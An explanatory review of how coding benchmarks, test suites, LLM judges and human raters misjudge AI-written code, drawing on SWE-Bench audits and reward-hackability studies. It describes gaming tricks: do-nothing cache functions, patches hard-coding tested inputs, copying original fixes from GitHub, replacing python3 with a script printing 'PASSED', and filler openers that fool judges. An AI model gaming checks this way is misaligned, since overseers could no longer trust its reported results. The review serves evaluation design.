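One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a new cache layer in Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. A cache stores results so that a program does not have to fetch or compute them again. Here `setJSON` stores a value, and `getJSON` looks one up and reports whether it found it. Dan and colleagues found that the hidden tests covered only the error cases, so an agent could pass with a `setJSON` that does nothing and a `getJSON` that always returns false. The software would then never find a stored value and would repeat the work every time. The engineers discarded the task.

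A false reject appears in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro from July 2026. The task asks for code that turns the entries in a book's table of contents into Markdown, a plain-text format. Its text specifies the spacing down to single characters and gives examples, but the hidden test expects something else:

```text
Task text:    " | Chapter 1 | 1"
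Hidden test:  "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

The example in the task text has one space before the first bar, but the test expects two. Because the test compares the strings character by character, it fails a patch that follows the text exactly and would pass one that ignored the example and printed two spaces. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies the project as OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue.

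Mismatches like this are common because the original programmers wrote the tests to check one change, not to evaluate other solutions written from the description alone.

### How often tests reject correct work

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports how many flaws remained in the problems that models often failed.

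The auditors examined the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original solution that a correct patch doesn't need. In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct patch that uses another name fails before the tests can check what it does. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single fault, but the tests cover all three that the original change fixed. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

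The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, and the auditors did not examine the other 362. Because they chose problems that o3 often failed, they were bound to find many tests that reject correct work. This selection would also have turned up few tests that accept wrong work, since a model rarely fails a task whose tests accept almost anything.

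The July audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automated filter that checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents based on OpenAI's Codex, which could run the tests and inspect the project, then investigated each flagged task several times. A researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

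The engineers were more likely than the agents to report tests that checked too little. This was the engineers' most common label on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' on 4.1%. Neither total includes broken tasks that the automated filter missed.

The best model's pass rate on these 731 tasks had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks that this model passed make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated detail or seen it in training. OpenAI's February audit found evidence that GPT-5.2 had seen such details in training. The model had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's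 written reasoning included a note that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some of the tasks. When a task's tests reject most correct patches, a model that remembers the original solution has a large advantage, so a pass may reflect memory more than programming skill.

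### How often tests accept wrong work

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for the opposite error by asking a model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan used 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. The model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and, in most runs, the first 30 lines of the correct fix. Rajan then ran the patches through the benchmark's grading program.

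Because a passing patch could still be correct, another model wrote a short program for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan compared each patch's results with those of the original fix and counted a task as "hackable" if a passing patch gave a different result on at least one input.

| Attacking model | Saw part of the correct fix | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
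|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is a stricter measure. A patch that differs from the original fix only on inputs the issue doesn't mention may be a valid alternative. But some of the passing patches were plainly wrong. One Django patch was supposed to apply a database connection's security settings but did so only for the exact file names used in the test.

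Without the comparison with the original fix, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 would have been 28.6%, because on three of its tasks the only passing patches were the correct fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not see the fix, 31% of the passing patches it offered as exploits were the correct solution.

These percentages show how many tasks accept some wrong patch when a capable model looks for one, not how many passing patches are wrong in ordinary use. To estimate the latter, Rajan examined patches from SWE-smith, a public training set whose creators had kept each patch because it passed the tests. Of the 873 patches that Rajan could compare with the correct fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on an input described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. A second model agreed about most of those and also marked others as wrong, so the estimate ranges from 6.4% to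 10.5%.

Estimates for another benchmark, DeepSWE, differ much more. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong, but reports that a project called TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined. The two audits covered different models and attempts. Rajan also counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three separate model reviews judged it wrong, so 0.9% is a lower bound. No person labelled any of the cases, and the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

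### What it took to repair a benchmark

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded another 89, about 66% in total. Automated audits first flagged suspicious tasks, and 23 contracted engineers then spent 404 hours on the benchmark.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
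| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading program or the environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 66% is much higher than OpenAI's estimate of 30% mainly because it includes repairs to the grading system, many of which only stopped it from running irrelevant tests. Without the last two kinds of defect, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's figure, although the categories do not match exactly.

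If a test required something reasonable that the instruction had left out, the engineers added it to the instruction and did not change the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, then wrote a program from the new instruction. The team kept the change only if that program passed the hidden tests. In one task from Vuls, a security scanner, the tests required the name `Sample` for an application whose folder was `Sample.app`. Agents that followed the original instruction kept the `.app`, and none of the tested configurations solved the task. After the engineers explained in the instruction that `.app` should be removed, all five tested systems solved it.

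With open internet access, a frontier model copied the original fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, so the other 114 successes had depended on access to the answer. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

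In V2, an agent can reach only the server that runs its model, and its copy of the project no longer contains the later history. The grading program also applies the finished patch to a fresh copy of the project. Previously, a script could receive full marks without editing any source code by replacing the `python3` program with one that printed "PASSED".

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The improvement over earlier results came partly from newer models and the removal of 89 tasks, so the score doesn't show that faulty tasks caused nearly all the earlier failures.

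The repairs did much less to fix tests that accept wrong work. The engineers usually discarded a task with weak tests instead of writing better tests, and they could do so only if somebody had noticed the weakness. Rajan later tried to pass 100 of the V2 tasks with wrong patches and found that 23 still accepted one. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but instead looked up the 16 tested queries in a table.

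### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch that solves the problem may still not be one that the project wants. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They could accept it or request changes, as in their normal work.

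The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68% of them. Since maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem, and others because they broke something elsewhere in the project. Many of the rejected patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

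A badly written patch that does what the issue asks should pass a test suite. Whether that is a false accept depends on what the person wanted. A maintainer who has to read and change the code for years will usually want more than a patch that works. In the study, GPT-5 had more patches rejected for poor code quality than the Anthropic models did.

The agents were at somewhat of a disadvantage because each had only one attempt and could not respond to the maintainers' comments, whereas a human programmer normally would. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so current models may do better. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with style and project conventions.

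The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, and its engineers mostly judged the tests and descriptions. A patch can fail a flawed test and also be wrong for other reasons.

### Filtering tasks before training

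Engineers can review a few hundred tasks by hand, but training sets are much larger. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team built a language-model agent to review its own tasks. The agent can read the project and tests and run commands. It checks whether each task's instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match the instruction. The team runs the agent several times and takes the majority answer.

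The Qwen Team compared these answers with human labels. On whether the tests match the instruction, the version with the best combined score had 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall. If these figures refer to the tasks that the reviewer approved, the human labellers judged that the tests did not match the instruction in about a quarter of those tasks. On whether the instruction was clear, the same version had 100% precision and 83.1% recall. Judging the match is harder because the agent must work out from the code what the tests check.

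The reviewer did better on this question when it was given the original fix. When it had only worked examples, its precision and recall were both 78.7%. Adding the fix raised recall by more than eight points and lowered precision by nearly three.

The team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more often low-quality than tasks it solved frequently. This agrees with OpenAI's experience on SWE-bench Verified. If a trainer assumes that unsolved tasks are just difficult, the model may make many attempts at tasks whose tests would reject a correct answer.

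An internal Qwen model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro than one trained on unfiltered tasks, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that the filter helps, but the comparison involved only one model. The SWE-Bench Pro result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because many of that benchmark's tests are faulty.

### Tests by the model that wrote the program

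If a model misreads a request, it can write a wrong program and a test that the program passes. Sion and April found that a model may also write a correct program but fail to test the parts that are easiest to get wrong. The tests then won't catch mistakes in those parts when somebody later changes the program.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services and a set of tests for each. A second instance of the same model also wrote tests, in a new conversation and without seeing the first one's reasoning or tests. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more. The researchers ran both sets of tests on programs with 46 planted faults. Each fault was a small change to a correct program, and the visible example tests did not catch it.

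The builder's own tests found 85.1% of the faults on average, and the second instance's tests found 95.4%. The difference came from 12 faults, 11 of which the second instance's tests found more often. One involved payments, where the service used a label called an idempotency key to recognise repeated requests and avoid charging a customer twice. The builder correctly tied each key to a user but never tested this, so a faulty program that tied the key to a login session passed all of the builder's tests.

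Sion and April repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second tester. It found 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as the second instance of Claude, so the result doesn't show that using another company's model is pointless. But the experiment shows that a fresh view of the task can help even when the model is the same.

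Separate authors can still make the same mistakes. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program had correlated failures. Tests are more independent when their expected results come from a person or a trusted program instead of another reading of the same specification. Sion and April recommend writing the first tests before looking at the code and keeping them hidden from the builder. If a test fails, the builder receives the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement it violates, but not the test itself. This makes it harder to adjust the program just enough to pass. Hidden tests may matter more for larger programs, since SpecBench, another study they cite, found that the gap between results on visible and hidden tests grows with the amount of code.

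An independent test can also be wrong. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would reject known wrong patches. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result on the correct fix, 65 rejected it. Some imported code from the wrong place, and at least one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. In Sion and April's study, only 0.7% to 2.3% of the second tester's tests were wrong. Sion and April used small services with precise specifications, whereas Rajan used an older model, and its tests had to fit into large existing projects.

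Running each new test on a correct program exposes most of these errors. Running it on the incorrect program it should reject is also useful. In one of Rajan's experiments, an AI judge read the new tests and concluded that they had repaired seven of eight weak tasks. Running the tests showed that they had repaired only one.

In Sion and April's study, writing tests from the specification alone also helped the second tester notice questions the specification left open, such as whether an empty idempotency key is valid. A person can answer such questions before anyone relies on the tests. But the specification also did not say whether an administrator may read every user's documents, and none of the testers asked.

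## Language models as judges

A test can confirm that a web page has a working "Save" button, but not that the page is pleasant to read. Programs that compare text also struggle with different ways of writing the same answer. A simple one, for example, rejects 12/36 when the expected answer is 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics training set in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct.

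An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score or compare outputs. It can recognise that 12/36 equals 1/3, and it can assess a page's layout. But wording, length and presentation can affect its verdict in ways they would not affect a string comparison.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge's prompt contains the task, the output and instructions for grading it, and the judge replies in a fixed format that a program can read. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple judge to train a model on factual questions. The prompt template comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It has slots for the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and includes examples of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The model receives a reward only when the verdict is "correct".

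A judge that has the correct answer only needs to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Without that answer, the judge has to solve the problem or find the mistake in a proposed solution, so it is most likely to fail on problems it could not have solved. But a reference answer can also lead the judge to mark down a good output merely for being different, as can happen with a reference program in testing.

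Some judges give each output a score, and others compare two outputs and pick the better one. A comparison doesn't require a consistent scale, but the winner may still be wrong if both outputs are. Comparing every pair also takes more judgments, since eight outputs need eight scores but 28 comparisons. Judges that give scores tend to default to high ones. In *The Verification Horizon*, the judge's prompts require it to use the full range from 0 to 10 and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The default prompt also limits a feature's score to between 4 and 7 if the judge's reasoning describes the feature as partial.

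The same judge can give different verdicts on the same output. One remedy is to ask it several times, or to ask several models, and take the average score or the majority verdict. Requiring every judge to approve an output reduces false accepts but also means rejecting more correct work.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall question with a list of criteria. For a hotel booking page, these might include that the calendar rejects past dates and that the price changes with the number of guests. The judge scores each criterion, and a program combines the scores. A low total then comes with a list of the failed criteria, which is more useful than a score of 4 out of 10 alone.

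The Qwen Team used rubrics to judge web pages that eight models had written for 671 tasks. Each task had an average of 25.9 rubric items. Of these, 37.7% concerned what the page does, 19.0% its content, 13.3% its visual quality and 12.9% its layout, and the rest covered ease of use and technical matters. The judge received the original request, the source code, any browser errors and several screenshots, including one with menus and other hidden sections open.

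The team reports that rubrics also made human raters agree more with one another, partly because the raters became less inclined to favour pages that looked impressive but did not work. It says rubrics brought the judge closer to human ratings too, but it gives no results for a judge without a rubric in this study, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Rubrics can leave out requirements just as specifications can. A rubric's score also depends on how much each item counts. If a page has a broken payment button and 24 correct details, a simple average gives it 96%.

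### Judges that use the product

A judge that reads code and looks at screenshots has to guess how a page behaves. It may see code for a drop-down menu and assume that the menu opens. The Qwen Team therefore built an interactive judge, which works in three stages:

1. A planner reads the rubric and information about the page, and writes a complete list of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
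2. A program performs these actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the rubric.

The team chose a fixed list of actions because an agent that decides each step as it goes costs more, and its mistakes accumulate. But the planner cannot change the list once the actions begin. If an unexpected pop-up covers the page, the remaining clicks may miss their targets, and a correct page could receive a low score.

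When the team trained a model on the verdicts of static judges, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. The team attributes the difference to the interactive judge scoring what the page does instead of its code. That is plausible, but the interactive judge still receives the source code, so it could still favor longer code. The evidence is a set of training curves, and the team gives no figure for the size of the effect.

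The Qwen Team used an agent to judge whole software projects. The agent turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the code, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. The team compared the agent's scores with the results of existing test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four programs per task.

Early versions of this judge often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in programs that could not start. In some runs the judge repaired the program before grading it, and in others it explained away failing tests. The team added instructions against these behaviors, and the share of tasks on which the judge picked the program with the best test results rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version of the prompt, with longer lists of rules and forbidden commands, lowered it to 59.6%.

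The team prefers the judge's overall score to the share of checklist items passed, because some items matter more than others. It also says the overall score correlated more strongly with the test results. This was true for the last two versions of the prompt, but the share of items passed correlated more strongly for the first three.

A high score from this judge did not guarantee a working program. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the four models the team tried as judges, but the programs it gave a passing score, which the prompt defines as at least 8, averaged only 0.615 on the test suites. Some of that shortfall may come from tests that reject correct programs, but the judge probably also missed many faults.

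### Good rankings from unreliable comparisons

In the web-page study, the Qwen Team compared its static judges' verdicts with people's. The table gives results for two judge models, each with a default and a stricter prompt. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 if they are identical. The fourth column, calculated from another correlation the team reports, shows how many of the 28 pairs of models the judge put in the same order as people did.

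| Judge | Prompt | Spearman's correlation | Pairs of models in the same order | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 24 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 24 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 25 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 25 | 36.1% |

The judges ranked the models much as people did, but they agreed with people on fewer than half of the individual comparisons. The team counts 15,698 of these comparisons, which it calls "battles", but it doesn't define the term or explain how it treated ties.

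The judges agreed with people less than half the time. If both always had to pick a winner, that would be worse than a coin toss, which is hard to reconcile with the judges' good rankings. So the team probably allowed ties and counted it as a disagreement when the judge scored two pages equally and people preferred one. The results with the strict prompt fit this explanation, since it spread the scores out more, which should produce fewer ties, and agreement rose by one or two points. Comparing every pair of models on every task would give 18,788 battles, so about 3,100 are missing. The team may have dropped those in which people had no preference.

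If this is right, agreement of 40% does not mean that the judge preferred the worse page 60% of the time. Even so, there is a large gap between how well the judge ranks models and how well it judges single pages.

Averaging can explain the gap. Suppose people prefer model A's page to model B's on every task, while the judge prefers A's page on 40% of tasks, B's on 30%, and calls the rest a tie. The judge agrees with people only 40% of the time, but over 671 tasks A wins about 268 comparisons and B about 201. If the judge's errors are independent from task to task, B will win more comparisons than A in only about one in a thousand such studies. But someone who uses the judge to choose between two pages, and tosses a coin when it calls a tie, will get the better page only 55% of the time.

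A judge like this may be good enough to compare models on a benchmark but much less suitable for deciding whether to accept a particular page. The ranking evidence is also weaker than 671 tasks might suggest, because only eight models were ranked. A single pair of models accounts for the difference between correlations of 0.810 and 0.905.

Averages still contain some noise too. The team had its interactive judge score the same recordings from a 300-task benchmark five times, giving Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess. The rating of an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max varied by 26 points and that of Claude Opus 4.7 by 22.5, though the two models were only about 40 points apart.

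Averaging over more tasks also doesn't remove errors that all point the same way. If a judge favours long code and model B writes long code, the extra tasks only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Length, order and authorship

The Qwen Team's static judges favored longer answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns that weaker judges may also pass very long but wrong answers to factual questions, though it reports no measurement of this. A simple test for length bias is to pad some answers with irrelevant but harmless text and have the judge score them again.

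Cai and colleagues list position bias among the systematic faults of LLM judges. A judge with this bias tends to pick whichever answer comes first in the prompt, or whichever comes last, regardless of quality. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always come first will win 60% of comparisons against an equally good model. Randomising the order removes this advantage from the average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. Running each comparison in both orders, and counting a tie if the verdict changes, addresses both problems but requires twice as many judgments.

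Judges may also favour their own output. This is harder to establish, because the output might deserve the higher score, or the model might be repeating its own misreading of the task. GPT-5.3-Codex's verdicts on its own Verus specifications can't show whether authorship affected them, because no other model judged the same specifications. A better test would be to give several judges the same wrong outputs from several models and check whether each judge accepts more of its own model's mistakes than the other judges do.

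### Stock phrases that pass as answers

A phrase that contributes nothing to the solution can make some judges accept a wrong answer. Cai and colleagues report false-accept rates of 35% to 66.8% for answers that begin "Let's solve this problem step by step". A training algorithm that rewards such answers could teach a model to produce the phrase instead of a solution.

The figures appear to come from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which studied judges that supply rewards for training. It tested them with meaningless symbols and with "reasoning openers", phrases that normally introduce a solution. The openers usually caused more false accepts than the symbols, and the weakness persisted even when the judges used more advanced techniques to reach a verdict. One possible explanation is that such phrases often come before correct solutions in the judges' training data.

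Cai and colleagues attribute the range to "popular specialized verifiers, such as GPT-4o", but GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024, so it is unclear which judges produced the lowest and highest rates.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* also found that extra training data greatly reduced the problem, so it is not inherent to LLM judges. Neither paper shows whether the judges in use in late 2026 reject such phrases without special training. Anyone who relies on a judge can easily test it by submitting one of these phrases alone as the answer to a few hundred questions. The phrase answers none of them, so every pass is a false accept and nobody has to label the results.

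### Near misses

Other wrong outputs fool a judge because they are almost right. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with a judge that decides whether an agent has completed a task on a desktop computer. The judge extracts the key requirements from the task description, then selects the most relevant screenshots from the run before making its decision.

The researchers took runs that people had confirmed as successful and changed each one slightly. Some changes made the run narrowly fail, such as saving a file under almost the right name or in a similar-looking folder, and the judge wrongly accepted 12% of these runs. Other changes were harmless, such as a resized window or an extra browser tab, and the judge correctly accepted 94% of those.

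These rates give a Youden's index of 0.82, which is good for a judge. But *AgentSynth* reports that leading agents succeeded on only 18% of the easiest tasks and 4% of the hardest. If every failed run were as hard to recognise as a near miss, about 63% of the runs that the judge passed on the easiest tasks would be real successes, and about 25% on the hardest. Most failures are probably more obvious than a misspelled file name, so the actual precision should be higher.

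Human reviewers also checked the judge on 100 ordinary runs and agreed with 88% of its verdicts. This figure does not separate false accepts from false rejects, so it does not show how many failed runs the judge accepted. The reviewers' agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

Low image resolution may explain part of the difficulty. To save tokens, Xie and colleagues reduced the screenshots from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 960 × 480, which could make a one-letter difference in a file name hard to read. They also built *AgentSynth* around GPT-4.1, and a current model with full-size images might catch more near misses.

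### When judges make the same mistakes

Using more judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed eight LLM judges' verdicts on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge chosen at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones.

If the judges had made their mistakes independently at that rate, about 15% of the 11,015 wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more judges. The actual share was a third. Some wrong answers evidently persuade almost any judge, perhaps because the error is a small slip in an otherwise sensible argument. Judges may also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text.

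A majority vote among judges corrects mistakes that only a few of them make. If most judges accept a wrong answer, the vote accepts it too, even if a few judges rejected it.

Iyengar gives an example of how this can lower precision. Of 100 answers, 40 are right and 60 are wrong. Every judge accepts the same 36 right answers and rejects the other four. Among the wrong answers, 36 are persuasive, and each judge has a 75% chance of accepting any one of them. The other 24 are obviously wrong, and each judge has a 5% chance of accepting any one of them. The table shows the average result when a majority decides.

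| Number of judges | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 28.2 | 56.1% |
| 3 | 36 | 30.5 | 54.1% |
| 9 | 36 | 34.2 | 51.3% |
| Very many | 36 | 36 | 50.0% |

Adding judges almost eliminates the chance that an obviously wrong answer will pass, but it makes a persuasive wrong answer nearly certain to pass. It doesn't help with right answers, because the judges already agreed on them.

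Whether a vote helps depends on both kinds of answer. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k judges. For a given base rate, the vote lowers precision exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁,

that is, when voting raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

An increase in false accepts does not by itself lower precision. Suppose the wrong answers are the same as before, but each judge now has a 60% chance of accepting any right answer. A single judge passes 24 right answers and 28.2 wrong ones on average, so precision is 46.0%. With very many judges, all 40 right answers and 36 wrong ones pass, and precision rises to 52.6%.

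Real judges may or may not meet this condition. On MATH-500, Iyengar simulated a majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a judge drawn at random from the eight. The vote raised the false-accept rate from 50.7% to 53.4% and the true-accept rate from 93.1% to 95.5%. The false-accept rate rose proportionally more, and precision fell on 61% of the problems. But the losses were small and average precision stayed at about 72%, so the extra verdicts were mostly wasted.

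On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut false accepts by a quarter and raised true accepts by 7%. Average precision rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, with improvement on 86% of the questions. The verdicts for both sets come from a 2025 release. Newer judges probably accept fewer wrong answers, but they could still agree on the ones they do accept.

*The Verification Horizon* gives a small example of the same trade-off, in an agent that checks whether a training task's tests match its instruction. When the Qwen Team increased the number of votes from three to five, recall rose from 76.6% to 85.1%, while precision fell from 73.5% to 72.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set containing 47 well-matched tasks, of which the agent approved 36 with three votes and 40 with five, while its wrong approvals rose from 13 to 15. Two more wrong approvals could easily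 be chance. But with five votes the agent also found more good tasks, which may be worth a slight loss of precision if good tasks are scarce.

Anyone deciding how many judges to use can compare one judge with the majority vote of several on a few hundred human-labelled outputs. The same labels can help correct the judge's scores. The sample needs enough convincing wrong outputs, because those determine whether extra votes help or hurt.

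## Human reviewers and users as the reference

An error rate for a test suite or an LLM judge is only as reliable as the reference labels used to measure it, and the most trusted labels usually come from people. These people differ in what they know and what they can judge. The person who set the task knows what it is for, but often looks only at the finished product and may be unable to read the code. An expert reviewer can find a security hole that this person would miss, but has to work out the intent from a written description. A paid annotator usually follows a written guide, labels work done for strangers, and may know little about the field.

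Qualified reviewers can also lack the expertise for a particular case. For *OneCodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in code review, second reviewers abstained on 8 of 100 cases, several times because they did not know the programming language or framework. Outsiders also have trouble judging users' satisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the emotions annotators perceived often differed from those users reported.

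### How often experts agree

How much experts agree depends heavily on how much the question leaves to judgment. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, raters applied narrow pass/fail criteria to each piece of work. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters reviewed 150 automatic checks, each meant to enforce one of a software project's rules for contributors.

Other studies asked broader questions. In *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms from reviews of research papers. Annotators for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) sorted code-review comments into bugs found, valid suggestions and noise. Annotators for *VeeReview* (2026) classified pairs of building and verification work in pull requests.

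| Study | What the raters decided | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether the work met one criterion | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* | Whether to accept a check | 0.940 | 0.72 |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Whether a criticism was correct | 0.858 | 0.28 |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work was better | 0.71 | – |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | How significant a criticism was | 0.599 | 0.31 |
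| *CR-Bench-v2* | What kind of comment it was | 0.48–0.75 | – |
| *VeeReview* | How to classify a pair | – | 0.154 |

The two raters in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* almost always agreed when they could compare a check with a quoted rule or a prepared set of cases. Six of their ten disagreements were about checks that applied to more situations than the rule covered.

Narrow criteria make raters agree, but someone still has to choose them. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had several people write rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and any two differed in length by 3.6 items on average. Fewer than half of the pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one case the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* therefore shows that raters read its criteria alike,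 but not that the criteria cover everything a client would want.

Practice doesn't always remove disagreement between raters. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations about conflict resolution and project management reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration. People also disagree with earlier decisions. METR's maintainers, for example, disagreed with their own projects' decisions to merge some patches.

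Reviewers can agree on most items and still disagree about the ones that matter most. The scientists agreed on the correctness of 85.8% of criticisms, but kappa was only 0.28 because they considered most criticisms correct and would often have agreed by chance. If both scientists in each pair rejected the same share, each rejected about 11 criticisms in 100, and the two rejected the same criticism in about 4 cases in 100. So when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, is 0.82 for the same labels, and the paper describes this as almost perfect agreement. Agreement on the rejected items is more useful for evaluating a check that is supposed to catch wrong work.

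### Settling disagreements

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Two annotators labelled 10 items together and refined their written guide until they agreed. They then labelled 90 more separately, discussed every disagreement and chose a final label. This is a common form of adjudication, the process of turning conflicting labels into one.

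Before the discussion, the annotators agreed on 80 of 90 labels for whether and how a user had objected to the agent's work. They agreed less when rating a whole session's success from 0 to 100, with an intraclass correlation of 0.50, where 1 means the scores match perfectly. They averaged these scores unless they were more than 20 points apart, in which case they chose a score together.

Discussion can correct a slip, such as an overlooked message, but it can't recover an intention that neither annotator knows, and the more confident person may simply prevail. The adjudicator may also have a stake in the result. *VeeReview*'s first author took part in adjudication, so the study used each rater's original labels as its main references. Its kappa of 0.154 was far below the minimum of 0.61 that the researchers had set in advance, so they did not treat agreement with these labels as a reliable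 measure of their tool's accuracy.

A final label also doesn't show how contested a case was. *OneCodeReviewBench* left its seven disagreements and eight abstentions unresolved, and OpenAI published separate counts from its engineers and its agents when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. Readers can then see how much a result depends on whose labels they accept.

### Why agreement is not proof

Two annotators can make the same misreading, just as a model that writes both a program and its test can repeat a misreading in both. Agreement between people who have the same training or instructions, or lack the same information, is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

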